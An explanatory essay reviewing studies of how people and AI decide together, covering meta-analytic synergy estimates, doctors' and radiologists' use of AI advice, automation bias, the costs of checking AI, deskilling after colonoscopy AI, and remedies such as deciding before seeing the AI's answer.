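Giving a Nevada referee an hour for each ruling instead of five minutes costs money. If the aim is accuracy, that money is well spent only if the referee and the software together reach better rulings than the software would alone. Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either would alone. Experiments often find augmentation but find synergy much less often.

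### 1,955 comparisons

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis, which pools many experiments into one estimate. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. To compare very different tasks, it converts each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

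(There is also a small correction for small samples.) If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means doctors with AI score 5 points higher on average.

On average, people working with AI scored higher than people working alone, with a g of 0.53 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.61). On that test, a gain of this size would lift an average doctor above about 70 percent of doctors working without AI. But the pairs scored lower on average than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.35 (95 percent interval −0.52 to −0.18).

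The second estimate is less certain. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, and researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't. Leaving out eight experiments with extreme results shrinks the estimate to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair, because whichever partner scored higher alone is counted as the better one. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will score higher by luck. With 50 scores for each, the luckier one scores about 0.08 standard deviations above its true level on average, which explains some but not most of the shortfall.

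The first estimate may be too high, because small experiments reported larger gains than big ones. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

Results also vary widely between experiments, and about 93 percent of that variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. An average over students, programmers, artists and doctors is therefore a poor guide to how well people and AI will decide together in any one hospital.

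AI agents did nearly all the work of the meta-analysis. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and kept 420 after looking for and reading the full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step themselves, and a model from a different company then rechecked 30 at each step. Its decisions matched 90 percent of those made at the title and abstract step and 83 percent of those made at the full-paper step. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but finding none in 30 papers is compatible with such errors in almost one paper in ten.

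The best reason to believe the overall pattern is that the same researchers had already found it using conventional methods. Their 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and shares few papers with the newer study. It estimated augmentation at 0.64 and synergy at −0.23. The newer study's interval for synergy includes −0.23, so the two studies don't show that teamwork between people and AI has become worse.

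The 2024 study also found that the pair's performance relative to its better member depends heavily on who is stronger. Margondai and colleagues report that the pair beat its better member by 0.46 on average when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. In the 2026 study, people gained most from AI that was better than they were. These findings are consistent, because a weak partner gains a lot from a strong one but still makes the pair do worse than the strong one would alone. They are also a bad sign for synergy, since AI is becoming the stronger partner at more tasks.

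Pairs did better on both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.005 for augmentation and 0.031 for synergy). But the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the better results, because tasks that are easy to divide may suit teams for other reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested each feature of the experiments separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. If someone tests 20 features that make no difference, on average one will reach p = 0.05 by chance. To test properly whether dividing the work helps, researchers would need to give many teams the same task and choose at random which of them divide it.

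### Who is wrong, and when

A person and an AI can decide better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the person is right in 85 percent of cases and the AI in 90 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5 percent of cases, so at least one is right in 98.5 percent. But if the person is also wrong whenever the AI is, the person can never correct the AI, and choosing between their answers can't get the pair above 90 percent.

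| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Person errs wherever the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 850 |
| Only the AI right | 135 | 50 |
| Only the person right | 85 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 100 |

The pair reaches 98.5 percent only if someone picks the right answer every time the two disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 220 cases, and the AI is right in 135 of those, or 61 percent. A person who always defers to the AI gets 900 cases right. A person who tosses a coin to settle disagreements gets 875, which is worse than the AI alone, and one who picks correctly three times out of four gets 930. The pair beats the AI only if the person settles more than 61 percent of the disagreements correctly.

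Most real pairs probably fall between the two columns. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, describe the overlap by the correlation ρ between the partners' errors. If the person's error rate is e and the AI's is f, at least one of them is right in a share of cases equal to

1 − e × f − ρ × √(e(1 − e) × f(1 − f))

In the example, a ρ of 0 gives 98.5 percent, a ρ of 0.4 gives 94.2 percent, and the highest possible ρ, about 0.79, gives 90 percent.

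Guo and colleagues also derive a threshold for the correlation ρ, above which no rule that combines the two partners' answers using only those answers and each partner's confidence can beat the better partner. Their model assumes yes-or-no questions and a particular bell-shaped pattern of confidence. For two equally accurate partners who do only slightly better than chance, the threshold is a little over 0.5. The simple formula for the threshold fails when the partners are highly accurate. With accuracies of 85 and 90 percent, it gives about 4.8, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

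In a comparison of 145 people with 20 image-recognition models, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percent on average, and pairs above it had no measurable gain. But the theory leaves out discussion, and a doctor who talks a case through with a chatbot may reach a diagnosis that neither had at the start, so the threshold doesn't limit what they can achieve.

A more general condition comes from Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* It assumes only that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer becomes the final decision. The difference between the pair and the AI then comes entirely from cases in which the person overrides it:

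accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI = share of good overrides − share of bad overrides

An override is good when the person replaces the AI's wrong answer with a right one, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, and bad when they replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the AI is the stronger partner, the pair decides better than either would alone if and only if good overrides outnumber bad ones.

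Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven medical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then decided. They found synergy in three, meaning that the doctors and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. In all three, the doctors alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI. For example, doctors who judged videos of growths in the bowel were right 77 percent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, and together they reached 80 percent. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the two together were less accurate than the AI alone.

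Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Their own counts point to a different problem. In a study of knee scans, there were 223 cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 202 of them. In another 284 cases the doctor was wrong and the AI right, and the doctor switched only 46 times. These doctors were good at resisting the AI's mistakes and bad at accepting its corrections. In all four studies without synergy, doctors who started with a wrong answer rejected the AI's right answer more often than they accepted it. (The AI in those four was simulated, so doctors might treat real software differently.)

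### 227 radiologists and a chest X-ray program

An experiment with radiologists helps explain why doctors waste good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. The radiologists always saw the image. In some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each condition, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

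The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history helped slightly, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 percent. The AI wasn't given the history, so the radiologists had useful information that it lacked. A formula that combined each radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists. Combining the two could therefore have improved on either alone, though the gain over the AI alone would have been modest.

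When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, the gap between their estimate and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent. The shift helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combined the evidence with an equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

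The odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its output should multiply those odds. Someone who reasons perfectly has b = d = 1. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated the AI's output as entirely new evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

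Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's output were all new evidence, it would multiply her odds by 6 and bring the chance to 60 percent. But most of that evidence is a shadow she has already noticed, so the output should multiply her odds by only 2, which brings the chance to 33 percent. If she treats the shadow as new but gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 6, or about 2.4, and ends up at 38 percent. Her two mistakes nearly cancel out in this example, but often they won't.

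A radiologist who gives the AI's advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so this mistake can't by itself make the advice harmful. But if she and the AI are both relying on the same shadow, and she treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice and can go past the right answer. To avoid this, she needs to know how much the AI adds to what she has already seen, which is harder to learn than how accurate the AI is.

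Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This form of deferral would waste less of the information the AI and the radiologist each have than showing every prediction to every radiologist. The AI dates from 2019, so the accuracy comparison is old, but a better AI wouldn't necessarily fix the mistakes people make when they combine evidence.

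### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The best-known chatbot trial is now mostly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. Other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the suggested next steps.

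People using GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for people without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval of −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, using instructions that the researchers had written and refined.

The 92 percent needs some caution. It comes from three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over doctors working without it is 2 to 30 points. The scoring rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a chatbot can write in seconds, while the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case. Doctors had also summarised each patient's information beforehand, so the model never had to question a patient or decide which facts mattered. Goh and colleagues say their results don't support letting models diagnose without a doctor.

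The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have prompted the AI poorly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of these explanations has been tested.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a better design with 70 doctors. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its own assessment and could then summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI scored 75 percent at first, which was the study's baseline, and 82 percent afterwards. Some of that gain may have come from taking a second look. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85 percent. The AI alone scored highest, at 90 percent in the paper's abstract and 87 percent in its results, but its lead over the doctors with AI could be due to chance.

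*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, June 2026) reported a trial in which 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group wrote down their diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise. They had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 percent of cases, compared with 37.2 percent for doctors without AI and 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone.

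| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The scores aren't comparable between rows, because the trials used different cases and measures.

In the kidney trial, as with the knee scans, doctors accepted very little bad advice but rejected far too much good advice, so they did worse than GPT-5. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and doctors corrected themselves in 85 of them. Only one of their 69 right answers became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for doctors without AI. Doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard at first because they expected help, so their improvement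 to 57.5 percent probably overstates what the AI added.

Other recent trials mainly compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can show that AI helps people but not that people and AI together do better than AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a chatbot found the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that GPT-4 also raised doctors' scores on treatment decisions that had no clear right answer.

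The form of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though either gap could be due to chance.

Trials since 2024 have mostly overturned the earlier finding that chatbots don't help doctors, but they haven't clearly shown that doctors with a chatbot do better than the chatbot alone.

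### Would trained teams do better?

Many experiments give crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay, a short task with an AI they have never used. A doctor who uses the same software for years might learn when to trust it, so these experiments could understate how well people and AI work together in practice.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Bentegeac and colleagues summarise a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country. Doctors took a course on using AI, then scored 71.4 percent with a model, compared with 42.6 percent for doctors without one. Because the course and the model were tested together, the comparison doesn't show how much the course contributed.

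The objection doesn't apply to the medical results, because those participants were professionals. About 60 percent of the radiologists had already used AI at work, and all of them studied 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started. The judges who overruled risk scores were experienced too, and most of them did worse than the score. Even experienced people can misjudge whether AI helps them. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which 16 expert programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20 percent faster.

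One study did follow professionals for long enough to see their habits change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate didn't change.

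An hour-long experiment would miss a change like that. But the fall from 30 to 12 percent could mean that radiologists had learned which warnings to trust, or that they had stopped checking so carefully. If they came to accept everything the software reported, the pair would be exactly as accurate as the software on those findings, so synergy would be impossible. The hospital could find out which had happened by having specialists examine a sample of both accepted and rejected findings.

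AI may also perform better on short written cases than in a real clinic. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies by Chen and colleagues in which language models beat people in only 33 percent of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the doctors were experienced. If AI is weaker in real clinics, doctors have more to add there, and synergy becomes more likely. The MASAI trial found a benefit in real clinics, but it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no group in which the AI worked alone.

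So the objection is reasonable but mostly untested. A good test would randomly assign real cases to trained doctors, to AI, and to both together, and run for at least a year. If letting the AI decide alone would be too risky, it could record its decisions without anyone acting on them.

### Is accuracy the right test?

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, the philosophers Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that researchers expect too much of synergy, which only measures how a pair performs relative to the person and the AI alone. If a person is right 55 percent of the time and an AI 60 percent, they achieve synergy by reaching 62 percent together, which would still be very poor accuracy for medical decisions. If the AI is always right, synergy is impossible, even though a doctor who always follows it gives excellent advice. A pair can also achieve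 synergy on average while doing worse for one group of patients.

They also want researchers to account for the time people spend. If a doctor raises the number of right answers in 1,000 cases from 900 to 930 and spends ten minutes on each case, every extra right answer takes about five and a half hours of work. That may be worthwhile for diagnosing cancer but not for a sprained ankle.

Ferrario and colleagues start instead from the position of a patient who has to decide whether to accept a diagnosis without knowing if it is right. The patient has good reason to accept it if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate answers in cases of this kind. They treat past synergy as one piece of evidence of reliability. Other evidence includes tests on the relevant patients, sensible handling of uncertainty, staff training, and someone who monitors errors and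 answers for them.

This is a better standard than synergy alone, but it doesn't favour keeping a person involved as much as it might seem to. An AI working alone can also have a good record, careful testing and a hospital that answers for its mistakes. If reliability justifies the patient's trust, a doctor who makes the process less reliable weakens that justification. The doctor may still be worth involving for other reasons, such as listening to a patient who objects. A hospital could reasonably give up a point or two of accuracy for that, but it would need a much stronger reason to give up 20 points, the gap in the kidney trial.

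## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

A person has to notice a more accurate AI's mistakes to override it in the right cases. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause. A doctor makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong diagnosis from the software, and an error of omission by missing a tumour because the software didn't mark it. Most experiments study errors of commission, because researchers can deliberately make an AI give wrong answers and count how many people accept them.

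### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave did this in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant got seven puzzles like the bat and the ball, and together they made 9,593 attempts. Most had the option of using a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

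In Study 1, 121 people worked without a chatbot and 238 had access to one. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 25 points higher than with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and about 14 points lower when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives 15).

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
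|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Study 3, no reward | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The 80 percent figure makes the harm look larger than it was. More than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were wrong too, presumably often because they gave the same tempting answer. Many of those who "followed" the chatbot would therefore have been wrong anyway. A fairer estimate divides the fall in accuracy by the share of puzzles on which people opened the chatbot:

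14.3 points / 0.528 = about 27 points

People who consulted a faulty chatbot got about 27 fewer puzzles right in every 100 than they would have without it, assuming the chatbot made no difference to people who didn't open it. That is a large drop for puzzles that people can check with simple arithmetic.

People with access to the chatbot still solved more puzzles on average, about 51 percent compared with 46 percent for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people had behaved the same way with a more or less accurate chatbot, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than 36 percent of the time.

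Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, about twice the gain in accuracy. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident.

### Deadlines, money and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, this deadline cut accuracy from 47 to 33 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80 to 71 percent when the chatbot was right and from 20 to 12 percent when it was wrong. So people who used a correct chatbot under the deadline still did better than people who had no chatbot and no deadline. People followed 72 percent of the wrong answers they saw with the deadline and 75 percent without it, so the deadline didn't clearly make them easier to mislead.

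In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20 percent. They also accepted more of its right answers (92 percent compared with 88 percent).

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender. But the rewarded group also did much better than the others when neither had a chatbot. Compared with each group's score without a chatbot, a faulty chatbot lowered the rewarded group's score by 19 points and the others' by 12. The rewarded group may have rejected more bad advice mainly because they solved more of the puzzles themselves. They also received both money and feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped. That matters for hospitals, which can pay for accuracy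 but often can't tell a doctor the same day whether a diagnosis was right.

Across the three studies, people who consulted a faulty chatbot gave its wrong answer 73 percent of the time, overrode it correctly 20 percent of the time, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7 percent of the time. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had 4.4 times the odds of repeating the chatbot's wrong answer rather than correcting it. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to follow the chatbot's errors. Some of them probably already knew the answer and didn't need to be good at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

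### From puzzles to patients

Doctors know much more about their work than these participants knew about puzzles, and they have more to lose. But a diagnosis is much harder to check than the price of a ball, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that people defer more as checking gets harder.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the experimenters put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

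The doctors who got faulty recommendations scored 73 percent, and the others scored 85. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 percent interval, 8 to 20). If all the harm came from the three faulty recommendations, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 percent of the doctors consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger. The doctors' 20 hours of training didn't protect them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

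Experience helps people notice when the AI is wrong, but even experts often miss its errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with the help of AI suggestions, which were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82 and 46 percent of the time. A wrong rating on this scale isn't always a missed cancer, but a 36-point drop among experts is alarming.

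Results from ordinary practice are less extreme. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads heart traces. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors who had help from a chatbot wrote notes that looked no different from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but they may also have ignored good ones. The trial didn't test whether they noticed mistakes.

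People may respond similarly to bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whether or not it carried that label. This supports the objection that surrender to AI is largely ordinary deference, at least for a single piece of advice.

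### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A doctor who admits to being unsure can order another test or call a specialist. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit they are unsure. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

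In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6 percent. When the researchers paid 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and reminded people of this before every question, the figures were 41 and 8 percent. The figures were also similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

With no money at stake, people with AI gave the right answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people without it. So the AI led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

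This cost participants money. In the same experiment, participants with AI who were playing for money were right 17 percent of the time, declined to answer 2 percent of the time and were wrong the rest of the time. Under the payment rule, that is a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI.

The participants had some reason to trust the chatbot, because chatbots can answer many questions about films, nobody had told them this one was unreliable, and they had no quick way to check its answers. Several newer models got most of the same questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct. The experiments show that people often can't tell an invented answer from a real one, which matters most in the rare cases where a generally reliable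 system makes something up.

### Seventeen hours for one mistake

More accurate AI makes each check less likely to find anything. Suppose an AI gets one case in 200 wrong and a proper check takes five minutes. Even someone who never misses a mistake has to spend 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, for each one they find. In general,

time per mistake found = t / (e × d)

Here t is the time per check, e is the AI's error rate and d is the share of mistakes the checker catches. If the checker catches only half the mistakes, it takes 33 hours of checking to catch each one. If the AI improves to one mistake in 2,000 cases, even a perfect checker needs 167 hours to catch one.

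Checking can still be worth the money. If the checker's time costs $120 an hour, finding one mistake in 200 cases costs $2,000, which is worth paying to catch a missed cancer but not a misspelled address. But the checker does the work, while the hospital gets the benefit. Someone who skips a check will usually see no bad result, so they come to believe that checking is pointless.

People also pay less attention when a machine is nearly always right, which is reasonable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained automation bias and complacency by how people divide limited attention. Even when people are looking for something, they miss it more often if it is rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one,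 and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. European law asks overseers to stay alert to automation bias, but a legal duty doesn't remove these limits on attention.

The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans built a theoretical model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation can give a decision to a person or to an AI, and the person must make an effort to learn which choice is best. A more reliable AI can give the person less reason to make that effort. The organisation may therefore do better by giving the person authority, or even by investing less in the AI's reliability.

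A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows how improving an AI could leave more mistakes uncorrected. A reviewer catches 90 percent of an AI's mistakes when she checks. She gets a $50 bonus for each one she finds, and each check takes effort that she values at $1. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a check earns her $2.25 on average, so she checks everything and 0.5 percent of cases stay wrong. If the AI improves and is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, a check earns her 45 cents on average, which is less than the $1 of effort, so she stops checking. Then 1 percent of cases stay wrong, twice as many as before.

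The organisation could keep her checking by raising the bonus above $111, or it could accept the extra mistakes and save the cost of her time. But if it assumes she is still checking, it will believe its error rate is 0.1 percent when it is actually 1 percent.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of failing to use a helpful machine. *Trusting the Tool* calls this "disuse" and notes that false alarms often cause it. Doctors in the studies of knee scans and kidney cases rejected a lot of correct advice. A more recent experiment lets us compare the effects of the two errors.

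In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | What the doctors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | Switched to the right answer in 110 (64%) |
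| Right | Wrong | 48 | Kept the right answer in 31 (65%) |

The doctors were about equally good at accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. But the AI was usually right, so they had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They lost 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. Rejecting good advice reduced accuracy more than three times as much as the false reliance in the paper's title. Accepting bad advice could still be the more serious problem if those 17 mistakes were more dangerous for patients.

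Some people don't ask for help at all. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) gave participants two well-known puzzles, including the bat and the ball, and ready-made questions for ChatGPT. Participants could see its answers, which were always accurate, with a double-click. On average, they used fewer than one question across both puzzles and scored 49 percent.

### After the AI is switched off

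People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers sort images of tissue samples by whether they showed a made-up disease. Some volunteers had advice from an AI that consistently misclassified one type of image. After the advice stopped, they still made the same mistake more often than people who had never received the advice. A hospital that withdraws a faulty program may therefore have to retrain its staff as well.

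People may also lose skills they had before. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021, but only on some days. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

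This was an observational study, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. In the same study, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations even with AI switched on, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Trials suggest that AI normally raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Busier clinics or different patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The 19 doctors also had almost 28 years of experience on average, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. They may have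 looked less carefully after getting used to software that marked the growths for them. That would still be a real problem, but probably easier to reverse than lost skill.

Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

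| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This trial has weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, with no comparison group, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the results are still compatible with a fall to about 23 percent. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, appraises nine studies, including the Polish one but not the Norwegian trial, which had come out in June. Together, the two studies make rapid loss of skill look possible but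 far from established.

### Which remedies work?

A remedy has to help people tell good advice from bad, because one that only makes them more suspicious can easily do more harm than good. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors received good advice they needed 3.6 times as often as bad advice that could mislead them. At that ratio, a warning that made doctors 15 points better at resisting bad advice would gain almost nothing if it also made them 4 points worse at accepting good advice.

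One popular idea is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In the puzzle experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues, people who could try the puzzles first and then get help scored 67 percent, though they also had two attempts at each puzzle. People who had help available from the start scored 49 percent, and people without AI scored 33 percent. Trying first also doubled the number of questions people asked ChatGPT. The experiment shows that deciding first can reduce disuse, but it couldn't test whether deciding first helps people catch mistakes, because ChatGPT was always right.

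Among doctors, the benefit of answering before seeing the AI's assessment is less clear. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first ended up with slightly lower scores than those who saw the AI's assessment first. The main drawback of answering first is that it takes longer, since the doctor has to work through every case twice. But it also leaves a record of what the doctor thought, which a hospital needs if it wants to measure its doctors' skills.

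Forced delays have weaker support. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people wait for the AI's advice, decide before seeing it, or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but participants liked the most effective ones least. In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, extra time helped people solve puzzles but didn't clearly help them reject the chatbot's wrong answers. Waiting thirty seconds on each of 200 cases also adds up to 100 minutes. If the AI makes one mistake in every 200 cases and the delay raises the chance of catching it from 50 to 60 percent, people wait nearly 17 hours for each extra mistake they catch.

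The planted errors that Margondai and colleagues recommend address rarity more directly, because they make mistakes more common and let the hospital tell people immediately whether they caught one. The closest evidence is Study 3, which used a chatbot with planted errors. Feedback and payment together raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20 to 42 percent. That chatbot was wrong half the time, though, so the effect could be much smaller when planted mistakes are rare.

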